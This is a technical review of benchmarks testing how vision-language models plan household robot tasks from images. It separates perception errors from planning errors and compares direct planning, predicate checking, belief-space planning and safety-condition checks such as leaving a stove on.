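When a model plans from an image, a bad plan can result from misreading the room or from poor planning. Most image-based tests also reveal part of the scene in text, through object names, lists of actions and error messages, which strongly affects how to interpret their scores.

### Questions and plans in MFE-ETP

All six models in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 evaluation are long out of date, so the scores are history. The design is still useful because it tests parts of a planner's job separately as well as the whole. The 1,184 test cases cover 100 tasks, with images from BEHAVIOR videos and the VirtualHome simulator. In 270 cases the model has to write a plan. The other 914 are questions about objects, space and time, and task knowledge. These are the scores of the two best models on the questions, in percent:

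| Questions about | GPT-4V | MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|
| names of objects | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| properties of objects, such as openable | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| spatial relations | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| order and effects of events | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| which objects matter for the task | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| how to operate an object | 71.2 | 82.7 |
| order of steps | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| whether the goal has been reached | 83.0 | 63.0 |
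| average | 52.4 | 51.9 |

The other four models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5) averaged between 23% and 28%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are generally worse at perception than at understanding tasks. But the rows are hard to compare because the question formats differ. A model has to produce the words itself when it names objects. Questions about whether the goal has been reached are mainly yes-or-no, so a model that guesses could get about half of them right.

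GPT-4V planned 19 of the 100 general tasks correctly. It also did poorly on the other 170 planning cases, which reword the tasks to focus on one ability, for example by asking the robot to preserve only the rightmost food on the table. MiniCPM got none of the 270 right. Zhang and colleagues suspected a fault in their own set-up, so they tried MiniCPM's official website and got the same result.

Poor visual perception does not easily explain MiniCPM's planning score of zero. Its average on the separate questions was within a point of GPT-4V's, and it was better than GPT-4V at naming objects, judging spatial relations and ordering steps. Its planning answers contained extraneous material, so it may have had trouble with the long prompt and strict format. A model could score well on the separate questions and still fail to write a plan.

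The graders gave each plan one overall mark and did not separately score the preconditions and postconditions that the model had to write for each action. Those conditions could have helped to locate errors. For example, a model that writes that the apple is on the counter when it is on the table has misread the image, while a model that writes that the freezer is closed and then puts the apple inside has planned badly.

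### Was perception the obstacle?

Zhang and colleagues blame GPT-4V's failures mainly on object recognition and spatial perception. Their most direct evidence is an experiment on 50 of the tasks in which they gradually added true information to the prompt. They first identified the objects, for example by telling GPT-4V that the food on the table was an apple and a pie. Next they added spatial and temporal information, and then task knowledge.

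All three versions beat the original prompt, and the one with object and spatial information did notably better than the one with object information alone. This supports the diagnosis, since the model planned better when it didn't have to get this information from the images. Adding task knowledge to the object and spatial information made the results worse. True information about the task is unlikely to be harmful in itself, so the longer prompt may have distracted the model. The difference may also be partly chance, because each task is worth two percentage points.

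They also ran a linear regression. For each task, the outcome was 1 if GPT-4V's plan was correct and 0 if not, and the predictors were its accuracy on the eight kinds of question. Leaving out the constant, the fitted equation is:

predicted success = 0.40 × spatial + 0.14 × names + 0.09 × step order + 0.07 × operation + 0.06 × goal + 0.01 × properties − 0.04 × relevant objects − 0.10 × temporal

The equation predicts that a correct plan is 40 percentage points more likely when GPT-4V answers every spatial question about a task correctly than when it answers them all incorrectly, other things being equal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial perception matters most.

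There is too little data for much confidence in this ranking. Only 19 plans succeeded, which is few for estimating eight coefficients. The 914 questions are spread over 100 tasks and eight aspects, so GPT-4V's accuracy on one aspect of one task is usually based on about one question. The table of coefficients also has no margins of error. Zhang and colleagues caution against taking the negative coefficient for temporal perception at face value because so few plans succeeded, and the same caution applies to the positive coefficients. Even a reliable coefficient would show only that accuracy on the questions and success in planning are correlated, which could happen because some scenes are less cluttered.

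The spatial scores are also questionable because they come from GPT-3.5's marking. It gave GPT-4V 52.3%, whereas five human markers gave it 64.8%, the largest gap for any aspect that both marked. By the human marks, GPT-4V was better at spatial relations than at picking relevant objects (47.0%) or ordering steps (37.5%), so spatial relations don't appear to be its weak point.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider GPT-3.5 a reliable grader, because its scores and the human scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement. Recalculating the correlation from the seven pairs of averages in the paper also gives 0.95, so the reported figure seems to measure agreement between averages, not between scores for individual answers. Because the averages range from about 20% to over 80%, even a 12.5-point disagreement barely lowers the correlation.

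In the failed plans, GPT-4V overlooked or misidentified objects, especially in crowded scenes. It also misjudged what was within the robot's reach, so it left out necessary walking steps or added needless ones. In some images, the objects were hard to recognise even from the best available viewpoint. GPT-4V also repeated actions, invented actions outside the permitted list and failed on tasks with many objects. These errors look more like poor planning than poor perception.

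The model sometimes wrote conditional steps that were difficult to execute, or assumed a fact that it could not make out in the image. A conditional step can be sensible when the model has only one image and cannot look again. For example, "If the freezer is shut, open it" is a good step when the door is out of view. In an interactive test, the robot can go and check whether the door is shut.

### Three interactive tests

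*Visual Agent Bench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models in homes, computer games, phone apps and websites. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has two household parts, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, and also tests navigation and arm control. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) isolates how well a model changes its plan in response to what it sees. All three use closed-loop planning.

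| | VisualAgentBench, household part | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | AsgardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 181 | 300 | 300 | 108 |
| Limit | 100 turns | 30 actions | 30 actions | up to twice the known solution, but at least 20 actions |
| Feedback after a failed action | a text message | a text message, often with the reason | a text message, often with the reason | only that it failed |
| Best model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
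| Success rate | 41.4% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The tasks and rules differ between benchmarks, so the rising scores don't show progress over time. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 56.3% on EB-ALFRED but 23.4% on AsgardBench, which came out a year later.

### VisualAgentBench: finding objects with and without labels

A typical household task in VisualAgentBench is to put four bottles from a kitchen counter into the fridge. The model chooses one of 20 actions per turn, such as grasping, moving to another room, turning left, opening something or looking inside an open fridge. The robot can hold one object at a time, and it must be within reach of whatever it uses and open a container before putting anything in it. A task succeeds when every goal condition holds.

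Every visible object that matters for the task has a numbered box drawn around it, and the model refers to objects by number. The boxes help the model considerably because they show where to look and which objects are relevant. When Liu and colleagues removed these labels, the models did significantly worse, even though they recognise objects well in ordinary image tests.

Memory is another difficulty. Only the latest image stays in the conversation, so a model must write down the numbers of the bottles it sees on the counter before turning away.

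Liu and colleagues also trained openly available models on example runs. In some runs, the robot tries to put something into a closed container, fails, and then opens it. They found that training on such recoveries helped. Before training, the models could rarely follow the instructions and scored 0%. After training, the best model scored 16.0%.

### EmbodiedBench: good scores without the image

EB-ALFRED uses the AI2-THOR simulator and has eight types of action: find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice. "Find" takes the robot straight to any object. In EB-Habitat, the robot can only navigate to furniture and other places that hold things, so it may have to visit several to find a pear. The model may write several actions at once, and plans again if one is invalid. The attempt ends after more than ten invalid actions.

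Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with and without images. The success rates, in percent, were:

| | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED, all tasks | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| EB-ALFRED, objects described by their appearance | 46 | 52 |
| EB-Habitat, all tasks | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| EB-Habitat, objects described by their appearance | 68 | 74 |
| EB-Habitat, long tasks | 64 | 36 |

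Overall, the images made almost no difference. On tasks that refer to objects by colour or shape, such as "a blue container", GPT-4o scored six points higher without images, a difference of only three tasks in each group of 50. But on the long EB-Habitat tasks, removing the images lowered the score by 28 points.

A model can plan without images because the text provides much of the information it needs. The list of permitted actions names the objects in the home, since each action includes its object, as in "find an apple". When an action fails, the message often gives the reason, for example that the robot is already holding something. On the basic EB-ALFRED tasks, removing this feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. The prompt also contains ten worked examples, and removing them lowered the success rate to around 40%.

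Yang and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4o's failures from each of EB-ALFRED's six groups of tasks. They classed 55% of the errors as planning errors, 41% as reasoning errors and only 4% as perception errors. Missing steps made up 23% and invalid actions 22%. In another 13%, the model stopped because it wrongly believed the task was complete.

Although this appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, the 4% is weak evidence that GPT-4o could interpret images well, because a model that hardly needs the image has few chances to fail by misreading it. In the arm-control part of EmbodiedBench, where the image matters much more, perception errors made up 33% of GPT-4o's failures.

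The models still had trouble with object locations in EB-Habitat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of the basic tasks but only 38% of those that identify things by position, such as "the right receptacle of the left counter". GPT-4o dropped from 86% to 36%. It completed 34% of the position-based tasks without images, so the images evidently didn't help it work out which receptacle was meant.

### AsgardBench: one instruction, several correct plans

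Tupini and colleagues designed their tasks so that the right plan depends on something visible. The instruction to make coffee, drink it, and wash and store the mug is the same whether the mug starts clean or dirty, and whether it is empty or already full. A dirty mug needs washing before use. If there is food in the sink, the robot has to remove it before washing the mug, because the tap won't turn on until the sink holds only dishes or cookware.

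The model has twelve actions, including FIND, PICKUP, PUT, CLEAN and TOGGLE_ON. FIND moves the robot to an object, so the model doesn't have to plan navigation. If a cupboard is too full, PUT automatically tries others of the same kind. On each turn, the model writes a plan for the rest of the task, but the simulator carries out only the first action. Kitchen tasks also require the robot to leave the fridge closed and the tap off.

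Tupini and colleagues checked that every task was solvable by first having a program with full knowledge of the scene complete it. They also made the images easier to read by removing the pepper shaker, which looked too much like the salt shaker, moving slices of bread apart, and drawing a translucent hand over any object the robot was holding.

They then varied the images and the feedback. In the text-only conditions, the model received the list of objects, the rules and its past actions but no images. In the table, "result" means the model was told whether each action succeeded, and "reason" means it was also told why an action failed. All figures are success rates in percent.

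| Model | Images, result | Images, no feedback | Images, reason | Text, result | Text, no feedback | Text, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 |
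| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 21.3 | 41.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 |

On AsgardBench, adding images at least doubled the success rate of every model in the table when the only other feedback was the result of each action. GPT-4o had done as well without images as with them on EB-ALFRED, but it failed almost completely without them on AsgardBench. Both benchmarks use the same simulator, so the difference is probably that AsgardBench's text gives the model less of the information it needs.

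The best models still score well above zero with text only. A model that cannot see whether a bowl is dirty can wash it anyway. If an attempt to put food in the bowl fails without explanation, the model can also infer that the bowl may need washing, because the rules forbid putting food in a dirty bowl.

Explaining why an action failed can partly replace images. Qwen scored 38.3% with explanations and no images, compared with 32.4% with images and feedback only on whether the action succeeded. Kimi's score with images dropped slightly when explanations were added, from 68.8% to 66.4%, although Tupini and colleagues write that detailed feedback raised performance for all models. Perhaps the images already showed most of what the explanations contained. With images but no feedback, Kimi's score fell by 13.6 points, probably because some changes, such as a toaster turning on, are hardly visible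 in this simulator.

To save money, Tupini and colleagues did not run the three strongest models in the other feedback conditions, so it's unclear how much those models depend on being told whether an action worked. Small differences in the table also mean little, because scores varied between runs even at a sampling temperature of zero, and GPT-5.2 had only one run.

The most common failures involved losing track of the scene. Weaker models tried to pick up a second object while holding one, or repeated the same few actions until the test stopped them. Stronger models more often ran out of steps. Some errors were clearly visual. GPT-4o mistook a reflection for a fire in a pan, and GPT-5.2 mistook a green shape at the bottom of the image for a stool the robot was holding.

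Removing the translucent hand lowered Kimi's score from 68.8% to 61.4% and that of another model, GLM-4.6V, from 30.6% to 15.7%. Almost every action depends on whether the robot's hand is empty, so misreading this one fact can spoil an otherwise sound plan.

ActPlan-1K, a 2024 benchmark by Su, Ling and colleagues, includes household activities in altered situations. Tupini and colleagues point out that the models it evaluates write their plans offline and never have to revise them during execution. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model accounts for an unusual circumstance from the start, but not whether it can repair a plan after discovering one.

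### Newer models

These published results cover models up to mid-2024 for VisualAgentBench, early 2025 for EmbodiedBench and the turn of 2026 for AsgardBench, so they don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Researchers still use some of the tests. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026), for example, uses EB-ALFRED to test whether training on examples of failure makes a model better at tracking prerequisites and ordering actions.

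*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested newer models on ALFWorld, a household benchmark derived from the same tasks as EB-ALFRED. Gemini 4 completed 16 of 20 tasks. Of the five tasks that involve putting away two objects, Gemini 4 completed four and GPT-6 Astra completed two. With so few tasks, a rerun could easily change the ranking.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers twelve robot benchmarks in which GPT-6 Astra also controls the robot's movements. It matched or beat the best published results on most of them, but long household activities in BEHAVIOR were among its weakest areas. Some of the difficulty came from precise movement, but the model also often struggled to tell which condition of a task was still unmet. In a prototype test, it sometimes lost track of the side effects of its actions, such as a refrigerator it had left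 open.

### Separating a perception error from a planning error

Removing the images shows whether a model uses them. To find out whether the model misreads them, an evaluator has to repeat the task with an accurate text description of the scene. If a model puts the apple into a closed freezer when given only the image, but opens the door first when the text says the freezer is closed, the original error was probably one of perception. If it still omits the opening step, it planned badly despite having the necessary fact.

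A fair comparison needs some care:

1. **Keep everything else the same.** Both runs should include the image, the goal, the action rules and the same kind of feedback.
2. **Describe the whole scene,** not just the relevant objects, because choosing those is part of planning.
3. **Update the description after every action** if the test is interactive. Otherwise the model has the facts at the start but has to see each later change for itself.
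4. **Run each version several times**, since a model may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks in this way, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds with the scene supplied | Fails with the scene supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with the image alone** | 35 | 5 |
| **Fails with the image alone** | 25 | 35 |

The success rate rose from 40% to 60% when the model was given the facts. This fixed 25 failed tasks, which suggests that those failures came from perception. But five tasks that had succeeded now failed, either by chance or because the longer prompt distracted the model, so some of the 25 improvements may be due to chance too. The 35 tasks that failed both times had some other problem, such as a missing step or a misunderstood goal. The model may also have misread the image in those tasks, but we can't tell from this comparison.

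Zhang and colleagues' experiment on 50 tasks comes closest to this design. They added object information before spatial information, which also begins to show which kind of fact the model was missing. An evaluator could go further by supplying only the names of the objects, then only their positions, then only states such as open or dirty. For a single failed plan, comparing the preconditions the model wrote down with the actual room is a quicker way to find what it was missing.

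## Using a vision-language model to check conditions during execution

Comparing an action's preconditions with the actual room can explain why a plan failed, and a robot can make the same comparison before it acts. In this setup, a symbolic planner chooses the actions, and the vision-language model only checks predicates by answering yes-or-no questions about the camera image. The model doesn't order the steps, so it can't leave out one such as opening the freezer. But if it answers a question incorrectly, the planner can choose the wrong action.

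### One action, checked before and after

Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare predicate readers with direct planners. Their predicate reader starts by asking about every predicate that could hold in the visible scene. A template turns holding(bowl), for example, into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A standard planner called Fast Downward computes a plan from the answers. Suppose the plan for storing an apple has reached the action open(freezer):

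1. **Check the preconditions.** The model looks at the current image and answers whether the freezer is within reach (the schema requires a yes), whether it is open (no) and whether the robot is holding the apple (no).
2. **Act.** If every answer matches the schema, the robot opens the freezer.
3. **Check the postconditions.** The model looks at a new image and answers whether the freezer is open (yes).
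4. **Continue or replan.** If the answers match again, the robot goes on to the next action. After any mismatch, the system discards its record of the visible scene, since a failed action may have had side effects such as knocking over a bowl. It asks all the questions again, and the planner writes a new plan.

This works well when the model's answer is correct. If the door stuck, the model reports it as shut, and the new plan starts by opening it. If the door did open but the model reports it as shut, the new plan again starts by opening it, and the simulator rejects the action because the door is already open. The model then receives the same image and will probably give the same answer. Merler and colleagues show an error of this kind, in which a model classified an open sliding window as closed because it detected no gap between the panes and the frame.

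The opposite mistake can end the attempt immediately. In one block-stacking task, the model wrongly classified an orange block as not being at the top of its column. The planner therefore had no legal way to move the block and found no plan. Merler and colleagues also tried giving the model its earlier answers again after a failure, but this hardly changed the success rate.

### ViPlan's results

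ViPlan has 75 household tasks and 75 tasks of stacking coloured blocks. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the five best, which have 27 to 78 billion parameters, with eight methods. Four are direct planners, which write either a full plan or only the next action, with or without reasoning first. The other four are predicate readers, with or without reasoning and with or without the reminder. Every method can try again after a failed action and receives the simulator's facts about objects that are out of view.

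These are the average success rates in percent:

| Tasks | Shortest solution | Direct planners | Predicate readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, simple | 4–6 actions | 58 | 11 |
| Household, medium | 8–10 | 27 | 1 |
| Household, hard | 11–15 | 18 | 3 |
| **Household, all** | | **34** | **5** |
| Blocks, simple | 3–5 | 22 | 67 |
| Blocks, medium | 5–10 | 6 | 47 |
| Blocks, hard | 8–15 | 1 | 24 |
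| **Blocks, all** | | **9** | **46** |

GPT-5.2, which Merler and colleagues ran for reference, shows the same pattern. It completed 55% of the household tasks as a direct planner but only 5% as a predicate reader. On the block tasks, it completed 13% and 69%, respectively.

Reasoning before answering did not consistently help the five main models. For full plans in the household, it lowered their average success rate from 39% to 23%. One model often repeated itself until it reached its output limit, but quadrupling that limit raised the average only to 26%.

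### Why the household questions are harder

In the block images, everything is in view and each question has a definite answer. The stronger models were almost perfect at judging which block is on which. In the household, even the strongest models were below 90% on whether something is open, within reach or next to something else. Across all questions, the five models' accuracy in the basic version ranged from 46% to 80%, depending on the model and the difficulty. (Some of this may come from episodes that got stuck, where the same wrong answer counts many times.)

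Even when the simulator provides facts about hidden objects, the model has to judge visible objects from one viewpoint, which may not show whether a door is ajar. Household tasks also involve more conditions that affect one another.

"Within reach" is especially awkward to check because it depends partly on ViPlan's rules, under which walking to one object puts most others out of reach. The direct planner's prompt contains this rule and a list of past actions, so the model can infer what is within reach without using the image. The basic predicate reader's prompt contains neither. This difference in prompts may explain some of the gap between 34% and 5%. An evaluator could test this by adding the rule and the past actions to the predicate reader's prompt.

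### How small errors add up

According to Merler and colleagues, an episode can require up to 120 correct answers. If a single wrong answer made the episode fail and errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy would have a probability of 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, of completing a 120-answer episode. The probability would be about 9% with 98% accuracy and 89% with 99.9% accuracy.

Actual success rates can be much higher than this. On the hard block tasks, with the reminder, InternVL3.5 38B answered 98% of questions correctly and completed 64% of tasks. Most episodes probably need fewer than 120 answers, and some answers don't affect any action. With six blocks and four columns, the first round alone has 84 questions, but 24 of them are about which column is to the left or right of another, which no action depends on.

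For the same reason, average accuracy predicts task success poorly. Qwen3-VL 32B answered 97% of the questions correctly in the same test but completed only 4% of the tasks. It may have made more of its mistakes on questions that matter, such as whether a block is at the top of its column. Every move depends on that condition, and models found it harder to judge than the others.

Replanning helps if a later image corrects an earlier mistake. If replanning repaired half of the errors before they did any harm, 99% accuracy would be as good as 99.5%, and the chance of completing a 120-answer episode would rise from 30% to 55%. However, each round of replanning requires the model to answer many more questions, and it could get any of them wrong.

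Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a model mistakes a radio for a book, it may get every question about the book wrong. Suppose the 120 questions fall into ten groups of twelve, and the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. With 99% accuracy, the chance of an episode without errors is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. But correlated errors are harder to recover from, because a model that misread the scene once will probably misread it again from the same viewpoint.

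Even so, the household results are still poor. A model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would get ten answers in a row right only 11% of the time.

### Household scores without the image

To find out how much the methods depend on vision, Merler and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one and left the text unchanged. They did this for one model, InternVL3.5 38B. The success rates, in percent, were:

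| | Household, simple | Household, medium | Household, hard | Household, all | Blocks, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planner, real images | 44 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| Direct planner, blank images | 64 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Predicate reader, real images | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 83 |
| Predicate reader, blank images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct planner completed 18 of the 75 household tasks both with and without the images. Without them, it completed five more simple tasks, but the number of hard tasks it completed fell from five to zero. There was only one run, with 25 tasks per level, so either change could be partly chance.

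Some simple tasks hardly require vision. If the goal is to have three named windows closed, a model can plan to walk to each window and close it without looking at the image. For other tasks, the text about hidden objects may reveal where things are. A household score in ViPlan is therefore weak evidence that a direct planner understood the scene, as was GPT-4o's score on EB-ALFRED. The predicate reader can't succeed without using the image, but a direct planner sometimes can, so comparing 34% with 5% doesn't only compare how well the two methods understand the scene.

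### Why DKPROMPT found the opposite

In the DKPROMPT study, the predicate reader outperformed the direct planner, but only the predicate reader could replan. ViPlan lets both replan, and its direct planners did far better than its predicate readers on household tasks. The DKPROMPT result is good evidence that checking and replanning works better than following a fixed plan, but not that a symbolic planner chooses better actions than the vision-language model.

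The difference in replanning may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies also used different models, tasks and simulators. The choice of model clearly matters. Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026), in *SYMBOLIZER*, reran ViPlan's two approaches with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and both rankings reversed. The direct planner completed 3% of the household tasks and the predicate reader 31%. On the blocks tasks, the direct planner completed 77% and the predicate reader 33%.

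Azirar and colleagues attribute their lower scores to using a cheap model. That doesn't explain why the same model planned so well with blocks but so badly in the household, and a formatting problem could be involved. In any case, ViPlan's averages for five models don't establish which approach is better for a given kind of task.

### Planning for several possible states

ViPlan's predicate reader turns every answer into a definite fact, even if the model was almost undecided. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, keep the uncertainty. Their system, RoVLaP, works as follows:

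1. **Read probabilities.** For each predicate, the program looks at how much probability the model gives to "true" and to "false" as its next word. If the model favours a third answer, meaning that it can't tell, the predicate gets a probability of 0.5.
2. **Combine images.** The program multiplies the odds from successive images. Two images that each give a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) together give odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94.
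3. **Collect likely states.** Starting with the most likely state of the room, the program adds others until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold.
4. **Find one plan for all of them.** A conformant planner looks for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the collection.
5. **Replan when necessary.** The program does this if the collected states become too unlikely, if the next action might be illegal in one of them, or if the plan ends without success.

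Suppose a bowl is on the counter with probability 0.7 and in a closed cabinet with probability 0.3. With a threshold of 0.9, the plan has to work in both cases, so the robot opens the cabinet before it fetches the bowl.

Azran and colleagues tested the system on ViPlan's household tasks with GPT-4.1, and removed the simulator's facts about hidden objects. The success rates, in percent, were:

| | Direct planner | Predicate reader | RoVLaP |
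|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0 | 40.0 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 7.1 | 21.4 | 57.1 |
| Hard | 33.3 | 0.0 | 66.7 |

RoVLaP also needed fewer plans, calling its planner 1.9 times per hard task, compared with 10.3 for the ordinary predicate reader.

The percentages are consistent with 15, 14 and 9 tasks, a total of 38, or about half of ViPlan's 75. Azran and colleagues left out the other types of task because the conformant planner sometimes ran forever on them. They chose the tasks without regard to whether RoVLaP succeeded, but a planner that never finishes would also fail in a real home. If all the excluded tasks counted as failures, RoVLaP's overall success rate would be 36% instead of 71%.

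Without the hidden facts, the direct planner completed 7 of the 38 tasks (18%). In Merler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 had those facts and completed 59% of all 75 tasks. The sets of tasks differ, but such a large gap suggests that much of direct planners' ViPlan score comes from having the hidden facts.

RoVLaP also uses looser schemas. When the robot may or may not be holding a book, its plan is to place the book on the shelf, walk to the book, grasp it and place it on the shelf. If the robot's hand is empty, the first step does nothing. In the original schemas, that step would be illegal, but Azran and colleagues turned several preconditions into conditional effects. (As printed, the plan also breaks their own rules, because the robot never walks back to the shelf.)

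They prove that the collection includes the true state if the probabilities that the model gives to wrong answers, added up over all predicates, total less than the threshold. A familiar weakness of this guarantee is that these probabilities must be lower on average when there are more predicates. With 84 predicates and a threshold of 0.9, the average must be below about 1.1%.

A second result is that repeated looks will eventually correct the estimate, assuming the model rates the true value of every predicate as more likely than the false one in every image that shows it. If the model keeps misreading an open window as closed, the assumption fails, and multiplying the odds will wrongly increase the estimated probability that the window is closed.

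### Exploring before planning

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the robot gathers facts before it plans. During this first phase, the vision-language model chooses where to go, what to open and when to look more closely, while a hand-written controller tracks what the robot has inspected. The controller records a fact, such as an apple being in the fridge, only if several viewpoints support it or the robot confirms it by interacting with the objects, for instance by briefly picking up the apple. The system collects only facts relevant to the goal, so it requires far less of the model than ViPlan's complete list of questions does.

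In the second phase, a language model writes the plan, but the program blocks any word fragment that couldn't be part of a legal action. After each action, the program updates the state and works out which actions are legal next. Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations and concentrates on those that seem to lead towards the goal. Because every action is legal, the finished plan is always executable under the schemas, but it can still fail in the home if the first phase got a fact wrong.

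The tests cover 200 VirtualHome problems and 134 episodes of ALFWorld. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model and method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, direct planner | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, two phases | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct planner | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, two phases | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, direct planner | 91.0 | 50.8 |

To test the parts of the second phase separately, Albinhassan and colleagues gave different planning methods the same facts from the exploration phase. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when it wrote a plan without search or blocking of illegal actions. Blocking illegal actions raised this to 32.3%, search alone raised it to 29.2%, and using both raised it to 95.5%. A plan made only of legal actions can still miss the goal, and without blocking, much of the search goes into plans that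 can't run.

Most of the remaining failures came from exploration, which failed on 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three model sizes. The model sometimes overlooked a small object, such as a fork that blended into the table.

The benchmark gives the two-phase system a formal goal, so the system doesn't have to interpret a request. The VirtualHome problems are narrow, with four kinds of goal and successful plans of at most eight actions. The robot carries out the finished plan without checking it again, so it wouldn't detect a dropped apple. ViPlan's check after each action is designed to catch this kind of failure.

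### Replacing the schemas with a simulator

Azirar and colleagues' SYMBOLIZER removes the need for action schemas. The vision-language model describes the whole state at once in a fixed format that rules out invented names and impossible combinations. A search program then tries actions in a simulator and prioritizes states with fewer unmet goal conditions.

On ViPlan's household tasks, SYMBOLIZER completed 92% of the simple tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. But the model read the household states from text descriptions in this test, so the scores do not show that it can identify those states from images. The method also needs a simulator that correctly predicts each action's effects. This replaces the work of writing schemas with the work of building a simulator, which may be worthwhile if a good simulator already exists.

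### The case for an external planner

In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help as part of a larger system. They argued that the model should supply knowledge and suggestions, and a program with explicit rules should make sure the plan is valid. A symbolic planner's output is correct whenever its schemas and initial state are correct. If the plan fails, someone can look for the false predicate instead of working out why a model wrote a particular step.

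ViPlan's household results show the limits of this argument, because a guarantee that depends on a correct state is of little use when the model can't read the state. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, found a similar difficulty. According to a summary by Albinhassan and colleagues, models were much better at translating scenes into PDDL than at planning from start to finish, but often missed relations between objects.

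Others, including Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp in their 2026 paper *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reply that models have become much better planners. The visual tests offer some support for this. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before writing a plan, its success rate on ViPlan's block tasks rose from 11% to 48%. Gemini-3-Flash completed 91% of the VirtualHome problems without a planner.

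The disagreement is easiest to test when the model already has the right facts, because perception errors then can't explain a failure. Albinhassan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. Given the facts from exploration and allowed to reason at length, Qwen3.5-27B planned successfully on only 16.9% of ALFWorld tasks, while the full system reached 95.5% from the same facts. For that model, the result supports Kambhampati and colleagues' position. Albinhassan and colleagues did not report the same test for Gemini-3-Flash, and their main comparison does not include an ordinary symbolic planner such as Fast Downward. It remains unclear how much a stronger model would gain from the search, or whether the search needs a language model once the facts are known.

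## Adding safety conditions to the check

A planner with perfect schemas and a correct state can still produce a dangerous plan. Suppose the goal is for soup to be hot and its pot to be on the table. The robot puts the pot on the stove, turns on the stove, waits for the soup to heat and moves the pot to the table. The plan counts as successful because every action is allowed and the goal holds at the end, even though the stove is still on.

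### What is possible and what is acceptable

An ordinary precondition describes what the robot can do, and a safety condition describes what it may do. For turning on a stove, they could be:

| Kind of condition | Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precondition | the stove is within reach and off | the checker rejects the action |
| Safety condition, before | nothing flammable is on or near the stove | the stove turns on and may start a fire |
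| Safety condition, after | the stove is off again later in the plan | the plan runs, but the stove stays on |

An evaluator could add the first safety condition to the schema as another precondition. But then a dangerous plan would count as non-executable, just like an impossible one. In a closed-loop test, the rejection would also give the model feedback about the hazard that it would not get from a real stove. The second safety condition can't be a precondition, because it concerns states after the action.

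### Attaching a condition to a step

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *IS-Bench*, give each safety condition a trigger, which is the action that makes it apply. A "pre-caution" must hold in the state just before the trigger. A "post-caution" comes into force after the trigger, and a later action has to satisfy it. In the earlier notation, where action aᵢ leads from state sᵢ₋₁ to state sᵢ, a condition g with trigger r works as follows:

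- **Pre-caution:** whenever aᵢ = r, g must hold in sᵢ₋₁.
- **Post-caution:** whenever aᵢ = r, g must hold in some later state sⱼ, with j > i.

For the stove, r is turning it on and the post-caution is `(not (toggled ?stove))`. A checker that already saves every state needs little extra code to check this.

A test of the final state alone would catch a stove left on but miss violations that depend on the order of events. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the robot puts an apple on a stained plate before wiping the plate. A pre-caution on placing food catches this mistake.

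The triggers for safety checks can also leave gaps. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao et al., 2026) describes a plan that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. IS-Bench checks for flammable materials when the burner is turned on, before the napkins are there. Another of its rules covers flammable materials near burners, but wiping the burner triggers that one. If the robot later turns the burner off, the plan apparently passes.

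Catching this requires an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use temporal logic for both kinds of rule. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the burner rules are:

- G(on(burner) → ¬near(napkins, burner))
- G(on(burner) → F ¬on(burner))

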